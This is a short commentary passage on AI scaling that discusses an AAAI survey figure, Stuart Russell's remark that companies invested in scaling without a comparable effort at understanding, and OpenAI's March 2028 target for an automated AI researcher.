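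The AAAI survey question was about scaling, so the result also bears more directly on the companies than on their critics. Anyone who cites the 76% against long-term safety research should cite it against data centres too. According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, told *New Scientist* that companies had made vast investments in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what was going on.

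OpenAI's target has one advantage over a vague promise. If March 2028 passes without an automated AI researcher, everyone will be able to see that the company missed its target, unless it has changed the definition by then.
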